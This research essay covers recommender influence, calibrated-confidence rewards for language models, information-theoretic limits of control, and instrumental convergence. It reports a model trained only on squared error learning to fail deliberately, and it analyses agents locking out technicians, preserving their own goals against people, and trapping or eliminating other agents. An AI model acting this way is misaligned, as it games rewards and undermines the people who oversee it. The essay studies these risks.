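Platforms can redirect clicks. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, in which showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested search engines without needing the companies' cooperation. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension, which randomly chose an arrangement for each search and applied it before the page appeared. It could swap two of the top three results or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but it never added anything. Anyone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. Over five months, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost all were on Google.

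Google's first result normally got 43% of the clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when it was swapped with the third. The effect was largest in searches with a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data. In those searches, adding advertisements and boxes and moving the first result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recruited their participants personally, so the sample was not representative, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

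Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. The rankings were thus close to performatively stable, meaning that an engine that ranked results by their clicks would have reproduced almost any of these orders. Relevance still mattered, since Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than the others did when moved there.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner combine the experiment's 66% figure with three assumptions to illustrate Google's influence over a competing shopping site. The assumptions are that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, that 70% of this arrives while the site is in one of the top two positions, and that the effect is a fifth smaller in the second position. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic.

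Feed algorithms can affect political opinions as well as clicks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, and neither change significantly affected partisanship or hostility between the parties. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the sample size as 4,965 users and adds that earlier experiments, which found little effect from turning off Meta's algorithms, could not show whether the algorithms had already shaped people's views.

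Influence can also pass through a recommender's training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour and adjusted their feeds, and engagement remained higher after the campaign ended.

### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

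None of these studies reports whether people became easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell conjectured in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommenders have this effect. He argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably.

A user who clicks more often can be harder to predict. If a user's click rate rises from 10% to 30%, the variance of each click rises from 0.09 to 0.21. Russell's argument is about knowing which item to show. Suppose a visitor wants politics on half of all days and sport on the others, and clicks only on what they want. A recommender that can show only one item, and can't detect which kind of day it is, gets a click half the time. It would get a click every time if it could detect what the visitor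 wanted that day, or if the visitor wanted only politics. Observing the visitor's preference and changing it would therefore produce the same number of clicks, so an incentive to get clicks doesn't establish which the recommender will do.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* argues that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, but that existing systems probably don't change users to make them predictable. Doing so is hard, and any gain in accuracy might be undetectable amid the noise and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like.

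The incentive also depends on how the recommender is trained. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that systems trained for long-run results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Many recommenders are instead designed as if preferences never change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) calls the effects of such systems on users unintended consequences. These systems may still change people a great deal, but they don't select recommendations for that purpose.

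Better predictions over time would not show that a platform had made its users more predictable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it is hard to tell whether a system has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave as its objective requires. *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) found very little research that measures predictability in recommender systems. It cites a study in which shoppers' visits to merchants were hard to predict in the short run but regular in the long run, though that regularity could be habit. The field experiments show that platforms influence clicks and some opinions, but the claim that platforms make people more predictable remains a conjecture.

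### Language models that state their confidence

When a language model answers a question and states its confidence, it is predicting whether its answer is correct, an outcome it controls. It can improve this prediction by judging its answers better, or make it perfect by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a reward designed to avoid this problem. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

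c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This reward rises with p and is never below the zero earned by failing deliberately, so the model should always give its best answer.

The balance between the two terms matters. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p, and a model with a 30% chance of being right expects −0.12. It would do better to fail on purpose and earn 0. The same problem arises with the logarithmic score, which adds the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The expected reward is then

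p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance of being correct | Squared error | Squared error, double weight | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With double weight, deliberate failure pays whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With the logarithmic score, it pays below about 65%.

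Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer and S(q, c) the penalty for stating confidence q when the result is c. The penalty must be *proper*, meaning that honest confidence minimises its expected value. A small change in confidence then makes almost no difference to the expected penalty, so as p rises, the expected reward changes at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

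A better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward if and only if this expression is never negative. (The last line of their derivation omits λ, but their stated condition is correct.) For squared error, the difference in brackets is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so λ = 1 is enough. Doubling the penalty with λ still at 1 breaks the condition for p below 1/4. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough. Even if the reward for a correct answer is 5, a model with a 1% chance of being right has an expected reward slightly below zero.

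The single-weight reward still favours certainty, but not at the expense of accuracy on any one question. If a model is right half the time and cannot tell when, its expected reward is 0.25. If it learns to separate answers with an 80% chance of being right from answers with a 20% chance, its expected reward rises to 0.34. That gain of 0.09 equals the fall in squared error when the video platform discovered its two groups. Because p² curves upwards, a model with limited effort to divide between two questions also gets a higher expected reward from chances of 90% and 10% than from 50% on each.

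In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. For two-thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with answers grouped by confidence.

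| Reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0 |

Adding the squared error made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other datasets, it cut the average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large. With a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

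The last row is a practical example of deliberate failure. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded it only for low squared error. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the response that assessed the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

The logarithmic score had this effect in a simpler task, though not on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues showed the model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The model could also answer −1 with zero confidence, though −1 was always wrong. The model trained with squared error was right 34.4% of the time, while the one trained with the logarithmic score almost always answered −1 and was never right.

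The model must have had less than a 65% chance of answering many HotpotQA questions correctly, so it probably had an incentive to fail on those too. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether a model exploits the incentive depends on the data and the model's size. The instructions for the simpler task may also have mattered, because they allowed the model to answer −1 if it was really unsure. Training may therefore never produce deliberate failure, even when the reward favours it.

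Later work also uses squared error on its own. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a new entropy-based reward with an older one, 1 − (u − w)², where u is the model's stated uncertainty and w is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the model states its uncertainty honestly, the older reward has an expected value of 1 − p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is wrong. This value is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The reward is safe for training a model to assess a fixed answer, but if it also shapes the answer, the model can earn the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating full uncertainty.

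## How much must an agent observe before it can force an outcome?

An agent can weld the valve shut without observing anything, because a weld works whatever the timer's setting. Suppose instead that the agent can only leave the timer alone or rewire it to swap "open" and "shut". Rewiring it blindly leaves the outcome spread at 1 bit. But if the agent reads a perfect sensor first, and rewires the timer only when the reading is "open", the valve is sure to be shut. With the 90% sensor, the valve will be shut with probability 0.9. That sensor's reading yields 0.53 bits of information, and the outcome spread falls by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.47.

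Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) that each bit of information an agent gathers lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed without looking.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Write S for the starting state, A for the agent's action and X for the outcome. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is *blind* if the action does not depend on S and *sighted* if it does. (Control engineers call these open-loop and closed-loop control.) For a given set of available actions,

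H(S) − H(X) ≤ B + I(S; A)

The left-hand side is the entropy the agent removes. B is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove from any starting distribution of states. I(S; A) is how much someone would learn about the starting state S, on average, by seeing only the agent's actions, and it is zero for a blind policy.

Earplugs are blind because they muffle every sound in the same way. Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted because they detect the incoming sound and play its inverse. When switched off, they still muffle some noise, as earplugs do, but any further reduction depends on detecting the incoming sound.

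The proof needs only a few lines. Take the occasions on which a sighted agent chooses one particular action a. On those occasions it does just what a blind agent that always chose a would do, except that the starting states follow the distribution P(s | a). Since B covers every starting distribution,

H(S | a) − H(X | a) ≤ B

Averaging over the actions gives H(X | A) ≥ H(S | A) − B. Knowing the action can't increase the entropy of the outcome on average, so H(X) ≥ H(X | A), and therefore H(X) ≥ H(S | A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives the theorem, because H(S) − H(S | A) = I(S; A).

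If observation is the agent's only link to the state, its actions can carry no more information about the state than its observations did. The agent must therefore observe to force an outcome beyond what blind action can achieve. B measures how much it can achieve without observing.

### A guessing game

A computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

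The computer's string has 5 bits of entropy, since all 32 strings are equally likely. A blind player who enters 00000 changes nothing. One who enters 11111 changes the output only when the computer has picked 11111, which now becomes 00000. The output is then 00000 with probability 2/32 and never 11111, while each of the other 30 strings keeps its probability of 1/32. The output entropy is

(2/32) log₂ 16 + 30 × (1/32) log₂ 32 = 0.25 + 4.6875 = 4.9375

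Every other fixed guess except 00000 does equally well, and choosing among guesses at random does no better. Touchette and Lloyd proved that randomising never helps a blind policy.

Now let the player see the first k digits before guessing and fill in the rest with ones. For k up to 4, there are 2ᵏ possible guesses, and each turns one more string into 00000. The output is then 00000 with probability (2ᵏ + 1)/32, and the other 31 − 2ᵏ strings each keep their probability of 1/32.

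To apply the theorem, we also need B, which is 1 bit, more than the 0.06 bits the blind player removed above. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, entering 11111 would make the output certain and remove 1 bit. The player can't remove more than this from any starting distribution, because a fixed guess can only merge one string with 00000 and leaves all the others distinct.

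| Digits seen | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Least information the theorem implies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Seeing the first three digits reduces the output's entropy by less than one bit in total, while seeing the fifth reduces it by a further 2.83 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction, not the reduction from each further bit. The reduction also depends on how the information is spread across games. A player who sees the whole string in one game out of five, and nothing in the others, also gets 1 bit per game on average. Over many games, that player's output has an entropy of 4.49 bits, compared with 4.85 for a player who always sees the first digit.

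The last column shows what an outsider could infer from the change in entropy alone. The player who sees four digits uses 4 bits of information, but the theorem implies a minimum of only 1.17. Much of the gap comes from the step in the proof that replaces H(X | A) with H(X). When this player guesses wrong, the output still shows the first four digits, so the output is much less uncertain to someone who knows the guess. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, gets a minimum of 3.06 bits by using H(X | A), but an outsider would need to see the guesses to calculate it. A different starting distribution also raises the minimum. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information.

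The theorem would be false if B were defined using the starting distribution the agent actually faces. Suppose the computer picks its string from two equally likely possibilities and answers a wrong guess with a random string other than 00000. A player who knows which string it picked has 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind player is wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. Defining B from this starting distribution would make it −2.48, and the theorem would then wrongly imply that the sighted player must also increase the entropy. The correct value of B in this game is zero, which a blind player achieves when the string is known in advance. With the two-string start, one bit of information therefore leaves the sighted player with 3.48 bits less entropy than the blind player.

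### Unused information and blind control

Information about the state doesn't guarantee control over the outcome. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one never matches the computer's string. Their actions carry 5 bits of information but remove no entropy.

Acting on a reading can even make the outcome more uncertain. Suppose the timer is set to "shut" with probability 0.95 and the agent, again without welding equipment, rewires it whenever the 90% sensor shows "open". The probability that the valve ends up shut falls to 0.9, and the outcome spread rises from 0.29 bits to 0.47. Even after a reading of "open", the valve is more likely to be shut than open, so the agent should leave the timer alone whatever the sensor shows. The reading provides 0.12 bits of information, but this agent can't use any of it to force the outcome.

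Conversely, an agent may need no information at all. If one of the available strings made the computer output 00000 every time, a blind player could enter it and remove all 5 bits. B would be 5, and no result in the game would show that a player had looked. Welding the valve is an action of this kind. Touchette and Lloyd explain that rewiring requires information because it only rearranges the states, whereas an action that sends several states to the same outcome reduces entropy by itself. (The second law of thermodynamics still applies. They note that a blind reduction in a system's entropy must be offset by at least as large an increase in the controller and its environment.)

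A relay could do the rewiring, just as it could choose between plans A and B. Its action would carry 1 bit of information about the setting, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to learn that setting.

I(S; A) also excludes knowledge of how the world works. An agent that welds the valve blindly needs no information about the timer, but whoever chose the policy had to know that welding would hold the valve shut. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measured this knowledge in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible rule for how actions change the state is equally likely beforehand. They prove that, for any reward that is not constant, an optimal deterministic policy conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about which rule holds. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. There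 are mⁿ deterministic policies, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the best one, so learning which is best provides n log₂ m bits.

The limit of one bit per bit applies to entropy, and other measures of control can behave quite differently. For example, a display might show any million-bit message an agent types if the agent also enters a random 50-bit password, and stay blank otherwise. The agent can transmit about a billionth of a bit per attempt if it has to guess the password, but a million bits if it has read it. Observing 50 bits therefore lets it choose between vastly more outcomes. The theorem still holds, because a display that is almost always blank has almost no entropy to remove.

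### Low entropy and good outcomes

Welding the valve shut removes as much entropy as welding it open, even if the agent needs it open. John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, derived an identity that shows what entropy leaves out. Start with a utility u(x) for each outcome, and convert it into a preferred distribution

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

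where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives u(x) = log₂ Z + log₂ q(x). If p is the distribution of outcomes that the agent actually brings about, averaging over p gives

E[u(X)] = log₂ Z − H(X) − KL(p ‖ q)

The agent can't change Z, so it maximises expected utility by minimising the sum of the outcome's entropy and its divergence from the preferred distribution q. If an open valve has a utility of 3 and a shut one 0, "open" has a probability of 8/9 under q, and log₂ Z is 3.17.

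| Option | Outcome spread (bits) | Divergence from preferred distribution (bits) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Weld open | 0 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Weld shut | 0 | 3.17 | 0 |

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected to describing all optimisation as a form of compression. Suppose the world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them and is equally happy with the rest. The agent only has to reduce the entropy from 100 bits to 99.58 to be sure of a state it likes. The identity still holds, but most of the entropy in this case has no bearing on what the agent wants.

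The identity's division of a gain is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on the units of utility. In the table, moving from Wait to Weld open lowers the entropy by 1 bit and the divergence by 0.5 bits. If we instead give an open valve a utility of 1, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the divergence rises by 0.5 bits. We therefore can't use the identity to measure how much of an agent's success comes from making the world predictable.

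Entropy is an especially poor measure when a blind agent can reach an outcome that is predictable but useless. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it rains or without one when it doesn't. Staying at home counts as failure. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather into 0.08 bits of uncertainty about success. An agent that always stays at home always fails, which leaves zero bits. B is therefore at least 1 bit, so the Touchette–Lloyd bound doesn't imply that the successful agent knew anything about the weather.

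A generalisation from 2026 solves this problem by replacing entropy with distance from a goal. Let g be the distribution of outcomes the agent aims for. Here g gives success a probability of 1, but a goal can also be spread out, as when a poker player ought to mix raising, calling and folding. A policy's loss is KL(g ‖ p), where p is the distribution of outcomes in a given state, averaged over the states. Next, imagine a blurred version of the policy that takes each action as often as before but ignores the state. Then

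loss of the blurred policy − loss of the policy ≤ I(S; A) + correction

When the policy meets its goal exactly, p equals g and the correction disappears. The left-hand side is then the average divergence between the policy's outcomes and those of its blurred version. This can't exceed the average divergence between their actions, which is I(S; A).

An agent that always dresses for the weather has no loss. Its blurred version takes the umbrella at random and succeeds half the time in either weather, which is a loss of 1 bit. The successful agent's actions must therefore carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather. Staying at home no longer interferes with the comparison, because it never succeeds and so has an infinite loss.

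The agent that succeeds 99% of the time shows why the correction is needed. If it errs equally often in both kinds of weather, its actions carry 0.92 bits of information. Its loss is 0.01 bits, and its blurred version's loss is 1 bit. The difference of 0.99 bits is more than the information alone would allow.

### Holding an outcome in place

An agent often has to maintain an outcome against continuing disturbances. Touchette and Lloyd consider a chaotic system in which every available action stretches small differences between states by a factor of at least 2^λ per step. A blind agent in this system loses at least λ bits of certainty per step, so B is −λ. To keep the spread of possible states from growing, an agent must gain at least λ bits of information per step.

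Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, extend this idea to noisy systems that change continuously. They prove that information must flow from the system to the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to grow if control stopped. One of their examples is a bit that flips at random, which could equally be a faulty valve. If the valve flips γ times a day on average and the agent wants it shut for a share ρ of the time, the minimum rate in bits per day is

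γ(2ρ − 1) log₂[ρ / (1 − ρ)]

Without control, the probability that the valve is shut would start to fall at the rate γ(2ρ − 1). Multiplying this rate by the logarithm gives the rate at which entropy would start to rise. For a valve that flips once a day on average, keeping it shut 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits of information a day. The minimum rises to 2.54 bits for 90%, 6.50 for 99% and 9.94 for 99.9%, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 100%.

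The controller that achieves this minimum sometimes opens the valve when it is already shut. With a 70% target, it does this 0.43 times per day while the valve is shut. To never make this mistake, a controller would have to be sure that the valve was open every time it acted, which takes more information than a 70% target requires.

This limit does not apply to a weld that holds. Leighton and colleagues assume that the random flips continue and that the controller's actions are added to them, but a weld stops the flips. An agent that can only correct disturbances must keep observing for as long as it wants the outcome, while one that can remove their source may never need to observe the valve again.

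## Why does making the world predictable lead towards control of it?

Because removing the source of a disturbance can end the need to watch for it, an agent that dislikes uncertainty has a reason to go after the sources, and some of the sources are people. *Control-seeking* means acting to gain lasting influence over the sources of variation in the world, including other agents. The argument that forcing leads to control-seeking has three steps:

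1. Forcing needs causal influence. An agent can learn the valve's position with nothing more than a sensor, but to fix the position it needs something that acts on the valve, such as a welding torch.
2. Variation that keeps returning needs lasting influence. If the timer picks a new position every night, holding the valve shut today does nothing about tomorrow.
3. Other agents are a main source of variation. If a technician can undo the weld, the agent can't keep the valve predictable unless the technician is predictable too.

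The first step is nearly true by definition, and it can require very little influence. The other two steps depend on how far ahead the agent looks and on what the other agents are like.

### How the horizon changes the choice

Suppose the timer picks a new position at random every night. Reading the sensor costs 1 a day, and welding the valve shut costs 20 once. Either way the agent is sure of the position each day, and it cares about nothing else except the cost. Its *discount factor* δ is the weight it gives to a cost one day away, compared with the same cost today. Looking every day then costs

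1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ)

The agent looks when the discount factor is 0.9, because looking then carries a total penalty of 10, but welds when the factor is 0.98, because the penalty for looking rises to 50. The two routes carry the same penalty at 0.95.

Welding is worthwhile only if the weld lasts. If the weld breaks with probability f each day, and redoing it costs 20 each time, welding costs 20 + 20fδ/(1 − δ). At a discount factor of 0.98, the agent goes back to looking if the weld breaks on more than about 3% of days. If it breaks on more than 5% of days, welding is not worthwhile however patient the agent is, because the repairs then cost more than 1 a day on average.

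Now suppose the weld breaks only because a technician removes it, on one day in ten. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.98, welding costs 118, so it looks instead. But if it can also lock the technician out of the plant for a one-time cost of 25, the weld and the lock together cost 45, less than the 50 that looking costs. The technician matters to the agent only as someone who disturbs the valve, yet it pays more for the lock than for the weld. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 buys neither the weld nor the lock.

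Robotics researchers have built agents that influence others for similar reasons. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) describes a self-driving car that needs to slow down a human driver behind it. The car could predict the driver's response and react to it. But if it maximises its reward over many encounters, it also has a reason to shape the driver's habits so that later responses suit it. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) adds an explicit reward for stability. In one example, a robot plays beach volleyball with a partner who may dig for the ball or step back. If the robot can settle its partner into one habit, it doesn't have to learn how the partner's strategy changes. In simulations, robots with this reward coordinated better and got more reward from the task itself. A volleyball partner may welcome this influence, so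 controlling another agent need not harm that agent.

A short horizon is not a reliable safeguard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a longer horizon makes slow kinds of influence possible and gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh the initial loss. But it also cites cases in which an agent that looks only one step ahead has a reason to influence people, and cases in which a longer horizon removes the reason. The valve example can show both. Suppose a reading carries a penalty of 1, while a weld carries a penalty of 0.5 and then causes corrosion with a penalty of 1.5 on every later day. An agent that considers only today welds the valve, because that has the smaller penalty. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses to read the valve every day, because the discounted penalties total 10 for daily readings and 14 for the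 weld.

An agent's horizon may also affect how long it keeps control. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that far-sighted agents are more likely than short-sighted ones to keep a kind of power after they have finished with it. Carlsmith also expects demand for far-sighted systems, because people want help with long tasks such as running factories.

### Agents with unknown desires

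The agents above either wanted certainty for its own sake or saved money by having it. Would an agent whose goal was chosen without regard to certainty also tend to make the world predictable?

The question belongs to a debate about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Nick Bostrom, who named the idea, listed survival, resources, better technology, better thinking and the preservation of one's own goals as such means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about.

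Let W be a complete history of the world, D(W) how well W satisfies the agent's desires, and P_A(W) the probability of W if the agent performs act A. The expected utility of A is the sum of P_A(W) D(W) over all histories. Gallow treats the desires as randomly drawn, assuming that D(W) has the same expected value for every history, that it is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it, and that learning its value for one history reveals nothing about its value for another.

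Given any two acts, desires drawn in this way are equally likely to favour either one. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric about its average, so the difference is symmetric about zero. This holds even if one act has a certain result and the other could lead to a million different histories.

A bias appears when there are three or more acts. For this result, Gallow also assumes that each D(W) follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ. To someone who doesn't know the agent's desires, the expected utility of A then has a standard deviation of

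σ‖P_A‖, where ‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

Gallow uses ‖P_A‖, the *magnitude* of the probability distribution, to measure how little an act leaves to chance. The magnitude is 1 if the act is certain to lead to one history, and 1/√n if it could lead to any of n equally likely histories.

The value of an act with many possible histories is an average of many independent values, so most of the highs and lows cancel. An act with a certain result has only a single value, so it is more likely to be either very good or very bad for the agent. The agent takes only the best act, so it rejects a very bad act just as it rejects the second-best. Being very good matters more when there are more acts to choose from. Gallow illustrates this with three acts whose chances of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%, ordered from the act that leaves least to chance to the one that leaves most.

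The valve gives similar figures. Suppose the acts are Fix, Wait and Look, and an agent that looks does nothing with the reading. Gallow's histories record which act the agent chose, so no two acts share a history. Fix leads to one history and has a magnitude of 1, while Wait and Look each lead to two and have a magnitude of 0.71. With random desires, Fix comes out best 36.6% of the time, and Wait and Look 31.7% each. Looking is no better than waiting because the magnitude depends on how spread out the outcomes are, not on what the agent knows. Any bias towards certainty that results from random desires is therefore a bias towards forcing the outcome.

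The general formula for the probability that A is best is

∫ φ(x) ∏ Φ(x‖P_A‖/‖P_B‖) dx

where the product runs over every other act B, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. Gallow's proof has a small gap. It treats every factor in the product as rising with ‖P_A‖, but the factors fall when x is negative. The result still holds, as we can see by pairing each x with −x. If A has two or more rivals, the gain at x is larger than the loss at −x. If A has only one rival, the gain and the loss are equal, so the bias vanishes between two options.

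### How large the bias is

Gallow stresses that an agent can be biased towards an act and still be unlikely to perform it. For example, someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

The comparison may be too reassuring, because the formula allows a large bias. Suppose there are ten acts, one with a certain result and nine that each leave 100 equally likely histories. The certain act is then best 44% of the time, and each of the others about 6%. The certain act's chance of being best approaches 50% as the other acts leave more to chance, but it can't exceed 50%, since half of all draws make the certain act worse than average. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, or 25% when there are three.

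The 44% depends on assuming that the values of different histories are independent. Several readers of *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, objected to this assumption because an agent would probably place similar values on similar histories. If the values of any two histories that can follow the same act have a correlation of 0.5, averaging cancels out much less of the variation in those values, and the certain act's share falls from 44% to 17%.

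Similarities between acts can instead strengthen the bias. Suppose an agent cares only about the valve's position and can weld the valve open, weld it shut or wait. Waiting is worth the average of the two welds, so it can never be worth more than the better one. The same reasoning showed that free control is worth at least as much as free information. Gallow discusses a general case of this kind but prefers to include the act in each history, because a real agent may care how an outcome came about and might even like not knowing what comes next.

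The size of the bias depends on how desires are distributed, which is unknown here and has to be assumed. One reader of the draft argued that the only distribution worth using is the one that actual training methods produce. That seems right for predicting what real systems will do, but Gallow's result still works as a test of what follows from rationality alone.

### Would such an agent remove other agents?

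Another reader extended the argument, asking whether we should expect an agent to eliminate other agents if it tends to leave less to chance and a world with fewer agents is more predictable.

Gallow first replied that the bias is small, so even if the inference were sound, we should still think such an attempt very unlikely. But as the ten-act example shows, whether a small bias leaves the attempt very unlikely depends on the alternatives.

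A stronger reply is that the magnitude measures the predictability of the whole of history, including any attempt to remove people. The world might be easy to predict once they had gone, but a plan to remove them would have to respond to their resistance, which might be very hard to predict.

How much this matters depends on how long the history is. Suppose that if the agent leaves people alone, history branches in two equally likely ways each year, so that after T years there are 2ᵀ possible histories. If the agent tries to remove them, they can respond in 128 equally likely ways. Half of these end in success, after which nothing varies, and half end in failure, after which history goes on branching as before. The squared magnitudes are

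leave alone: 1/2ᵀ

attempt: 1/256 + 1/(256 × 2ᵀ)

For the first seven years, the attempt leaves more to chance than leaving people alone would, but from the eighth year onwards it leaves less. If we measure unpredictability by entropy, the change comes at 14 years. Resistance adds a fixed amount of uncertainty near the beginning, while people who are left alone keep adding more, so Gallow's reply is weaker for longer futures.

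The example also assumes that the world becomes quiet once people are gone, and Gallow doubts that we know this. If the world kept branching at the old rate, the attempt would never catch up. The agent could also be a source of variation. For instance, it can't easily foresee what it would choose after improving its own thinking. If it is novel and disruptive enough, protecting its own life may leave more to chance than ending it.

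Gallow's last reply was that other biases may counteract this one. An agent with random desires also tends to favour acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose it can take only one of five prizes, each offered on a different day. The first day's prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so the agent will usually wait. Other agents force decisions on it, so a future without them might offer fewer choices. Gallow doesn't know which bias would be larger in real decisions.

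A third bias, towards preserving its own desires, may lead an agent towards control. Suppose the agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that commits it to the first outcome. With independent random values, keeping its desires is better two times in three. People who might alter the agent's goals are then a threat to what it wants, though Gallow notes that they could be useful to it in other ways.

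The discussion also weakened the third step of the argument for control-seeking. One participant said that other agents are not random noise and often act predictably. Like other physical systems, they may or may not be chaotic. The reply was that removing them would still tend to make the world more predictable. Both points are reasonable. A technician who comes every Tuesday adds almost no uncertainty, so an agent that wanted to predict the valve would gain little by locking the technician out.

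### Agents whose goal is certainty

Rewarding an agent for a predictable world gives it a reason to favour one, whatever other desires it happens to have. In experiments by Rhinehart and colleagues, such agents froze boxes and shot monsters without being told to. The researchers warn that if several robots with these rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. An agent like this living among people or animals might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would do more to avoid future uncertainty.

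The warning extrapolates from experiments in which a single agent faced particles, a box or simple scripted monsters. None of these could anticipate the agent's plan or make their own. Robots that tried to trap one another might at first create a lot of uncertainty, as in Gallow's case of people who resist.

### Predictability and power

Writers on AI risk more often worry about agents that seek power than about agents that seek certainty, and the two can come apart. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and co-workers define an agent's power in state s as

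Power(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V* is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and the average E runs over many possible reward functions. This is how well the agent could do per period, starting from the next one, averaged over the goals it might have.

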